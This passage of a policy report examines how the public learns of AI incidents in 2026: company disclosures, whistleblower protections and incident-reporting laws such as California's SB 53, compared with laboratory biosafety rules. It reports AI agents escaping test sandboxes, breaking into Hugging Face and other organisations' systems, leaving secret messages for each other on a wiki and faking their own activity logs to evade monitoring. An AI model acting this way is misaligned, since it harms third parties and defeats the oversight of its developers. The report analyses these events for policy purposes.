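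### Companies that came forward

AI companies have nevertheless published much that no law required. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company had paused the model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

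Anthropic followed on 30 July, disclosing three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. Anthropic also said it had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

On 4 August two outside testers described more cases from July in which models had tried, sometimes successfully, to break into other people's systems. One tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, documented 19 actions by an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The same day OpenAI (2026) published its own notice about incidents at two testing partners. By early September Meta had also publicised incidents in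 which its systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, according to Mission Local.

Later that month OpenAI published an account of six incidents and set itself target deadlines. Outsiders can judge the company by these deadlines, but they could not tell if it missed one for an incident that only OpenAI had noticed.

### Does candour fill the gap?

These disclosures are evidence that AI companies sometimes tell the public about accidents without first being caught. OpenAI's August report gave dates for warnings that its staff had missed, information that no outsider could have discovered and that was bound to embarrass the company. Texas A&M had been far less open about its infections, even though the law required it to report them.

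OpenAI's silence about DseWiki may also have an innocent explanation. Willison finds a deliberate cover-up hard to understand, since the evidence was already on public websites. The company may have classed the messages as a research matter, as it said, leaving nobody responsible for announcing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction between a research finding and a security breach, because the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for another company.

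Yet the DseWiki case shows that what the public learns depends heavily on how the company classifies an incident. On 28 July OpenAI told the public that it had not found any other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. That was probably true of the wiki messages, which did not involve breaking into a whole platform. But someone at OpenAI had apparently seen them five weeks earlier, and the update did not disclose them. Larsen, one of the researchers who found the messages, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported them immediately. The NIH Guidelines also let an institution judge which accidents are significant, but they put its duty to report in writing, and its funder can penalise it.

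Companies also disclosed much of this information after outside pressure. OpenAI identified its models after Hugging Face had announced the attack and the two companies had compared evidence. It confirmed the wiki incident the day after Reuters reported it. Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when the subject was already in the news. The timing does not make Anthropic's disclosure insincere, but it is unclear how much companies would publish if the subject drew less attention.

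Companies that disclose incidents take risks that silent ones avoid. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led to demands from Congress, and California later sued the company over the attack. In late July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that the others' silence did not mean they had avoided such failures. Hammond had warned of the same problem with laboratories.

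Members of Congress tried to find out how common such incidents were. On 10 August, Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. Among other things, they asked OpenAI how often its models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests. OpenAI replied on 31 August, four days before the public read about DseWiki. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged earlier activity in May and June in a footnote but did not describe or count it. The members also asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, says Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

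## Can leaks and whistleblowing take the place of public records?

Leaks and whistleblowing can reveal things that no records request would, but they are a poor substitute for a right to records. Insiders choose what to disclose, and they take most of the risk. US law protects employees of AI companies mainly when they report to the government, which may keep the report secret. The two insiders who attracted the most attention in 2026 resigned publicly and mainly gave their opinions of the danger.

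### Four ways to speak up

An employee worried about safety can tell a manager, report to a public authority, resign and say why, or leak information to a journalist.

An internal report doesn't directly inform the public, although it may lead the company to fix the problem. It is usually the safest choice for an employee, but it still carries risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and an employee in this position usually finds it very hard to prove retaliation.

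An employee's report to an authority, such as a state attorney general, can start an investigation, and the law may forbid the company from punishing the employee for reporting. The public learns of the report only if the authority acts on it or publishes it.

A public resignation gives the public a named witness who has worked inside the company, but the employee loses a salary and sometimes shares. Most people who resign must still keep the company's secrets, so they tend to give their judgement of the company without the documents that support it.

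A leak to the press can make facts and documents public within days, but the insider may lose their job or face a lawsuit. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect people who give the secret to a reporter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

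### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, when the news site Vox revealed the practice, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or tell anyone about the agreements. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published leaked company papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Without those papers, the public would have had only Altman's account. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI had dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and told most former employees that it would not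 enforce it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

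The next month, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. They alleged that the company's agreements required employees to ask permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for whistleblowing. An SEC rule forbids obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible breach of securities law, and it also applies to companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange. OpenAI replied that its policies already protected such reports and that it had removed the ban on criticism. It also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns and later published its policy on raising concerns.

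Former employees can now criticise OpenAI more freely, but they still can't publish an internal accident report, because ordinary confidentiality agreements cover the company's documents.

### What the law protects

The table compares the main laws. The third column matters particularly for AI because an employee may see a serious danger that breaks no law.

| Law | Whom does it protect? | Which dangers can they report if no law has been broken? | Who may receive the report? |
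|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a "catastrophic risk" | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues |
| California's general law | All employees | None | Government bodies, managers and colleagues who can investigate |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, and many contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies and supervisors |
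| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and people who help them | None, but it covers breaches of many EU laws | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| Federal employees' law | Most federal employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Almost anyone, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release |
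| Federal contractors' and grantees' law | Employees of organisations with federal contracts or grants | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, GAO, certain other officials and managers |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former AI employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Government bodies and managers |

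SB 53 protects "covered employees", which it defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds this definition unclear. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of a company's safety team, and courts may have to decide between them. The bill originally protected any employee, but legislators narrowed this to "covered employee" in a late amendment, as the marked-up versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. Other employees can still rely on California's general law if they report a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading safety statement.

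A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents or of a huge cyberattack that a human directed. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they may find it hard to estimate the casualties from something that has never happened.

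It is therefore doubtful whether SB 53 would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the attorney general in June 2026 that agents were escaping their test environment. Loss of control is on the list, but the employee would have needed grounds to expect harm on that scale. According to Mission Local, a state official told legislators in August that even the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a company report. The act does not expressly protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, however great the danger.

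Contractors have less protection than employees. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected them too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of contractors among several changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". When San Francisco Public Press asked Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, about the last-minute changes, he could not recall key details. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in tests and to evaluate their safety, but SB 53 does not protect an outside evaluator who reports a danger if the company then ends the contract.

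### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and breaches of the act. The developer must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the act as a whole but counts this channel among its strengths.

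Such a channel might have helped at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because a report to the directors would have bypassed the leaders who misjudged the agents' messages. But a report can take a quarter to reach the directors, so one filed in late May, when staff first noticed the messages, might not have reached them until after the July attack.

The channel's anonymity is also weak. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not stop a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, which may be easy if only a few people could have written it. The company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, may run the channel. Employees need only good faith to use it, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for their belief, a stricter standard.

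An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the rules of proof favour the employee, who must show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can temporarily stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. The threat of a private lawsuit matters more than that penalty, because $10,000 would do little to deter a developer with billions in revenue.

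Whistleblowing under SB 53 gives the public little to read. The law exempts covered employees' reports to the attorney general from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must send legislators and the governor an annual report about them, but it can include only anonymised and aggregated information.

### Federal, New York and European law

No federal law specifically protects AI employees who warn of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would give employees who suffered retaliation their jobs back, along with lost pay and damages, according to his press release. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali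 and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

The bill would cover dangers far smaller than a catastrophe. For decades, federal law has protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and courts have not required them to wait for a disaster. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. That could help the public, since evidence presented in court is easier to see than evidence presented to an arbitrator.

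Even campaigners for AI regulation have not made whistleblower protection their first priority. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter urging the Senate to act, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups listed their minimum requirements for a federal law, including binding standards and independent audits. They said whistleblower protection deserved attention but did not include it among those requirements.

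New York already protects employees in every industry who report a substantial and specific danger. According to LawAI, a danger to a single person can qualify. Employees must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. The law is less useful for AI than it could be because the largest developers employ so many of their staff in California.

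The EU's directive goes further by protecting a person who goes public if the authorities fail to act on their report in time, or if the person has good reason to believe that the public faces imminent danger. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish. The directive's protection for such reports was due to begin on 2 August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but might struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

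### Why laboratory employees often have more protection

The law sometimes protects federal scientists who take their concerns straight to a newspaper. The Supreme Court confirmed this protection for federal employees in 2015, in the case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights to save on hotels, despite a warning about hijackings. The government fired him for breaking a secrecy regulation, but the court held that only a statute or a secrecy order from the president could remove his protection. A scientist at a federal pathogen laboratory could rely on the same rule to expose a faulty air filter, though the statute on select-agent secrecy might complicate some disclosures.

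Federal whistleblowers' protection depends on institutions that can fail. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the office that investigates their complaints, and for several months the board that rules on those complaints had too few members to decide cases.

A researcher at a private university can also have federal protection if the university holds a federal grant. The protection covers reports to Congress, an inspector general, GAO or certain other officials, but not to the press. An inspector general investigates complaints of retaliation, and the researcher can later go to court. State universities have their own rules. Texas, for example, protects public employees who report a breach of the law to an appropriate law-enforcement authority, but not those who report a lawful experiment because they think it is dangerous.

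Legal protection for insiders tends to depend on public funding, as access to records does. A worker at a privately funded pathogen laboratory relies mostly on state law and general rules such as workplace safety law. The position is slightly different at the several AI companies that sell services to the government, because the law on grantees also covers contractors. However, an employee might have to show that the danger was related to the government contract, and a test of an unreleased model often would not be.

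### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon argued the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such powerful systems.

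Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it easier to believe that he was sincere, but it does not help anyone check whether he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would in future.

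Neither company immediately answered questions about the resignation, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied on X that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for controlling a system far more capable than people. He was expressing a personal view, but it was unusually frank for a current employee.

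David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture "broken" and argued that AI developers needed to be as careful as the operators of a nuclear power station. He wrote that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then correcting the problems it found guaranteed occasional failures, and that these were getting bigger. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

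Many employees have also spoken up without leaving. By early September, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, Mission Local reported.

### Opinions and facts

The public learned from the letter and the resignations what well-informed people believed. Such opinions are evidence, especially when they come from people who have something to lose. But a reader who disagrees with Coxon about the pressures of competition cannot settle the question by checking a document.

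A disclosure of fact is different because somebody can confirm or disprove it. In 2024 Kokotajlo alleged that he had seen a breach of OpenAI's safety procedures. According to the New York Times, he said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine in India without approval from a safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied using the model in those tests, but confirmed it after checking again. The claim was hard to dismiss because Kokotajlo had named a company, a product and a country.

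Robinson's essay combined both kinds of evidence. The Hugging Face attack, which he used as an example, was already public knowledge. His description of the culture was a judgement, though he was better placed than most to make it because he had to write down how safe each new product was. Outsiders could test that judgement if they had records of what he and his colleagues discussed before each launch, but those records remain inside OpenAI.

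Opinions can still have large effects. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. The companies were also dealing with the discovery of the wiki messages and other incidents that month, so Coxon's resignation doesn't fully explain their response. But few documents released under public-records law have had a comparable effect so quickly.

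### What a records request would miss

An insider can describe things that nobody wrote down. When GAO staff asked Texas A&M about exposures in 2006, every key official who knew of them stayed silent. Any of those officials could have told GAO about the exposures that day, months before Hammond found a clue in the files.

Insiders can also explain what a document means. A log may record that staff closed an alert but not why, such as because they were tired of false alarms or afraid to delay a launch. Some of the most revealing discussions involve lawyers, and public bodies can usually withhold legal advice. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI's legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation of the agents, which OpenAI denies. A records request would probably not have produced an account of this kind, even from a state university.

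An insider can get documents out of a private company, which someone filing a public-records request cannot do. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of the company's internal research and gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. Facebook said that journalists had misrepresented the research, but outsiders could read much of it and judge for themselves. No AI company has had a leak of safety records on that scale.

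### Five tests of a substitute

Insider disclosures could replace public records only if they did what a records request does. The two can be compared on who can start them, whether they produce documents, whether outsiders can check the result, how regularly information arrives, and what happens when concerned employees leave.

Almost anyone can make a records request. Hammond didn't work at Texas A&M and, as far as is known, had no source there, but he could still demand its e-mails. Only someone with access to information can leak it, and at an AI company that may be just a few dozen people for a particular incident. A journalist can look for those people but can't make them talk.

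Public-records requests are also much better at producing documents, since a successful request produces a record that people can read. Most insiders offer their memories or opinions. OpenAI's exit papers were an exception, and their leak in 2024 led the company to change its policy within days. An employee who takes documents to California's attorney general has more legal protection than one who takes them to a newspaper, but the public may never see what the attorney general receives.

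Claims from an anonymous source are hard to check. Readers have to trust the reporter, who has to trust the source, and a company can deny the story in general terms without saying which parts are wrong. A record released under FOIA comes from the agency itself, and anyone else can check it by requesting the same document. Leaked documents can be nearly as good if the company accepts that they are genuine, though the insider may have picked the most damaging ones.

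Insiders are least useful for routine information. Someone can ask a university for its accident reports every year and check whether needle injuries are increasing. People seldom risk a career to reveal a minor accident or a near miss, so leaks tend to come after a scandal or a dispute. If no one at a company speaks for a year, outsiders cannot tell whether the year was safe. The attorney general's annual summaries may eventually show roughly how often employees in California report concerns, but not which companies they work for.

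Public records survive the departure of concerned staff better than leaks and whistleblowing do. The Texas A&M e-mails were still in the university's files a year after the infection, regardless of who had left. When critics leave an AI company, they take their knowledge with them. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who follow this advice can speak more freely, and losing them may push a company to change. But the company then has fewer employees who would use an internal channel, call the attorney general or talk to a reporter when the next accident happens.

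Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because the models and safeguards change every few months. Coxon could describe four months at Anthropic, but not what the company did after he left.

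## Could mandatory incident reporting carry over from laboratories to AI?

A duty to report incidents could carry over from laboratories to AI developers, and several governments have already created one. The main weakness of these AI laws is that they cover so few events. A laboratory must report a worker's exposure to a dangerous pathogen even if the worker stays healthy, while California's SB 53 mostly requires a report only after somebody has been hurt or the damage is enormous. State officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, and the public could not have requested the report even if it had.

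### What laboratories must report

The select-agent rules bind every laboratory registered to hold a listed pathogen or toxin, whether public or private. They cover three kinds of event, which the Federal Select Agent Program defines in its 2024 annual report. A theft is the taking of an agent without authorisation, a loss is a failure to account for one, and a release is either a worker's exposure to an agent or its escape past the primary containment barriers.

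A laboratory that discovers a theft, loss, or release of a select agent or toxin must contact the Federal Select Agent Program immediately and submit Form 3 within seven days, according to the programme's *Report of Theft, Loss, or Release of Select Agents and Toxins*.

The public sees only totals. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that two federal laws require the secretaries of health and agriculture to tell Congress every year how many notifications they received and of what kind. For 2024, the programme described the number of incidents as small and said none had created a significant risk to public health or agriculture. It also reports that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work with select agents since the programme began in 2003. Outsiders cannot check these statements against the individual reports, but they can see from the totals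 whether accidents are becoming more common.

The NIH Guidelines separately require incident reports from institutions that take NIH money for research with engineered genetic material, and the public can request those reports under FOIA. These institutions must also post the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held since 1 June 2025. If a committee discusses an accident, people living nearby can read about it without filing a request, unless the permitted redactions cover the whole discussion.

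### What California requires of AI developers

SB 53's reporting duty binds any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the four kinds of critical safety incident that such a company must report:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
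- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) becomes reality and causes harm.
- The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives the company in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

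Only the last kind can occur without anyone being harmed. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill by limiting some of the categories to events that "actually result in harm".

The company must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not add to the events the company must report.

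The report can be short. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, it includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports, though Cal OES does not have to review them.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries could be important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal use. But the summaries cover only the assessments a company has chosen to carry out, and the state keeps them confidential. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to make the companies publish their internal risk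 assessments.

SB 53 exempts both these summaries and the incident reports from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, it must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters points out that this report will not identify the models involved.

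This secrecy is stricter in practice than that for select agents, because a requester can seek a state university's own copy of an accident notice but not an AI company's. If California sent a report to a federal agency, FOIA would apply to that copy, though the agency could probably withhold most of it as confidential business information.

California might eventually stop receiving some reports. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own rules if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California.

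### The European, New York and Illinois laws

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must do so without undue delay and describe possible corrective measures. Serious incidents are those that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

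A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, fills in some of the detail. Its deadlines for a first report range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Hennis points out that the code also mentions near misses, which do not appear in the act. Signatories must take near misses into account when they review their own safety plans, but do not have to report them.

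New York and Illinois have passed laws, modelled largely on California's, that take effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that these laws shorten the main reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident. It finds that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

| Rule | Who must report? | What triggers a report? | Deadline | What can the public see? |
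|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select-agent rules | Every registered laboratory | Theft, loss or release, including exposure without illness | Immediately, then a form within seven days | Yearly totals |
| NIH Guidelines | Institutions with NIH money for research on engineered genetic material | Significant accidents, illnesses and violations | 30 days, or immediately for the more dangerous exposures | The reports, through FOIA, and committee minutes online |
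| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | An anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No routine publication of reports |
| New York and Illinois laws (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Depends on each law's secrecy provisions |

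### A laboratory exposure that makes nobody ill

Suppose a tube of the bacteria that cause tularemia breaks in a biosafety level 3 laboratory at a private university. A worker was holding it outside the safety cabinet and may have inhaled some of the bacteria. She takes antibiotics and never falls ill. The strain was genetically engineered, and the university receives NIH funding for such research.

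The select-agent rules class the worker's exposure as a release, so the university must contact the federal programme immediately and follow up with Form 3. It must also report to NIH immediately, because even a potential exposure at biosafety level 3 must be reported. It cannot delay either report to see whether she develops symptoms.

The public cannot obtain Form 3 from the federal programme, but the programme counts the accident in its yearly total. A requester can ask NIH for its separate report, which may have some details blacked out, and can read the biosafety committee's minutes on the university's website. If the same accident happened at a biotechnology company without NIH money, only the select-agent reporting duty would apply, and the public would see the accident only in the yearly total.

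The number of releases laboratories report depends heavily on counting exposures that cause no illness. In 2019, laboratories reported 219 releases, none of which made anyone ill, according to an official summary in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*. If the rules had required an injury, as most of SB 53's categories do, laboratories would have had no releases to report that year.

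The harmless cases also show where precautions are failing. Many of the releases in 2018 involved work outside a safety cabinet. Another 22 came from failures of protective equipment, ten from needle sticks and similar exposures, nine from spills and four from escaped animals. A regulator can use these figures to decide what to inspect before anyone gets sick.

### The Hugging Face attack under each AI law

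California officials have said that OpenAI did not have to report the July attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

This answer follows largely from the definitions. Three of the four categories do not apply, because the agents did not steal or alter model weights, nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

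The remaining category is harder to dismiss because it does not require an injury. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. SB 53 expressly excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. If the exclusion did not apply, reporting would depend on whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. People could reasonably disagree about that, and the company makes the first judgement.

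The New York and Illinois laws were not in force in July. They use much the same definition, so a similar attack in 2027 would probably raise the same doubts about whether it had to be reported. If it did, the deadline would be shorter.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU, but lawyers and analysts disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta argue that the attack may fall outside the act's definition of a serious incident, since it did not cause death, disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

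The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) found it unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The exemption is also harder to rely on for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, than for the unreleased model, because OpenAI had already released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June.

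The AI Office judged the disclosure in OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. In October the Commission also demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their systems, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI may not have been required to file its report, but the report still gave a regulator something to examine and question, whereas California had no such report to start from.

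### Did OpenAI report DseWiki to the EU?

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI also filed a report about its agents' messages on the German wiki. On 7 September, three days after the story broke, journalists asked the Commission about the wiki. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) also presents the report as one from OpenAI about that incident.

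Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reported that OpenAI had notified the EU about Hugging Face but not about the wiki. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have sent something about the wiki that the Commission did not treat as a formal notification. Neither the Commission nor the company has published the document, so the public cannot tell which explanation is correct.

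If OpenAI did report the wiki, it probably went further than the law required. The messages caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition, and The Next Web noted that they did not fit the code's categories for security breaches or serious harm either. Hennis suggests a company might report a doubtful case because, under the code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

Another incident points towards a narrower reading of the duty. As with DseWiki, outsiders made it public. On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and had apparently looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it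 could not confirm the claims about security flaws.

### California's defence of a narrow law

Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This limit has some merit. The state would learn little about the dangers of AI from a report that a criminal had tricked an AI company's employee into revealing a password, and other laws already cover stolen personal data. Cal OES might also miss an important report if it received hundreds like that one.

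But this defence does not fit the Hugging Face attack very well, because OpenAI's own models carried it out. A law could require reports of attacks by a company's models without requiring reports of attacks on the company. Similarly, the select-agent rules cover an escaped pathogen but not the theft of a laboratory's computers.

The governor's office defended SB 53 by saying that legislators had designed it to be updated as threats changed. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong and that he had worked hard to write one the governor would sign. By September he was arguing that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required reports of some events that increased the risk of severe harm, even if no harm had occurred yet.

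Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If Cal OES receives no incident reports, that may be because nothing reportable happened or because companies interpreted the law in their own favour. Legislators can ask to see the reports a company filed, but they can't easily tell whether it failed to report an incident.

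### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

On 21 August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for signs of serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

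The company had obvious reasons to make this request a month after the Hugging Face attack. An expert quoted in the article suggested that costly safeguards could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. OpenAI said its new precautions had required a lot of engineering and delayed its research.

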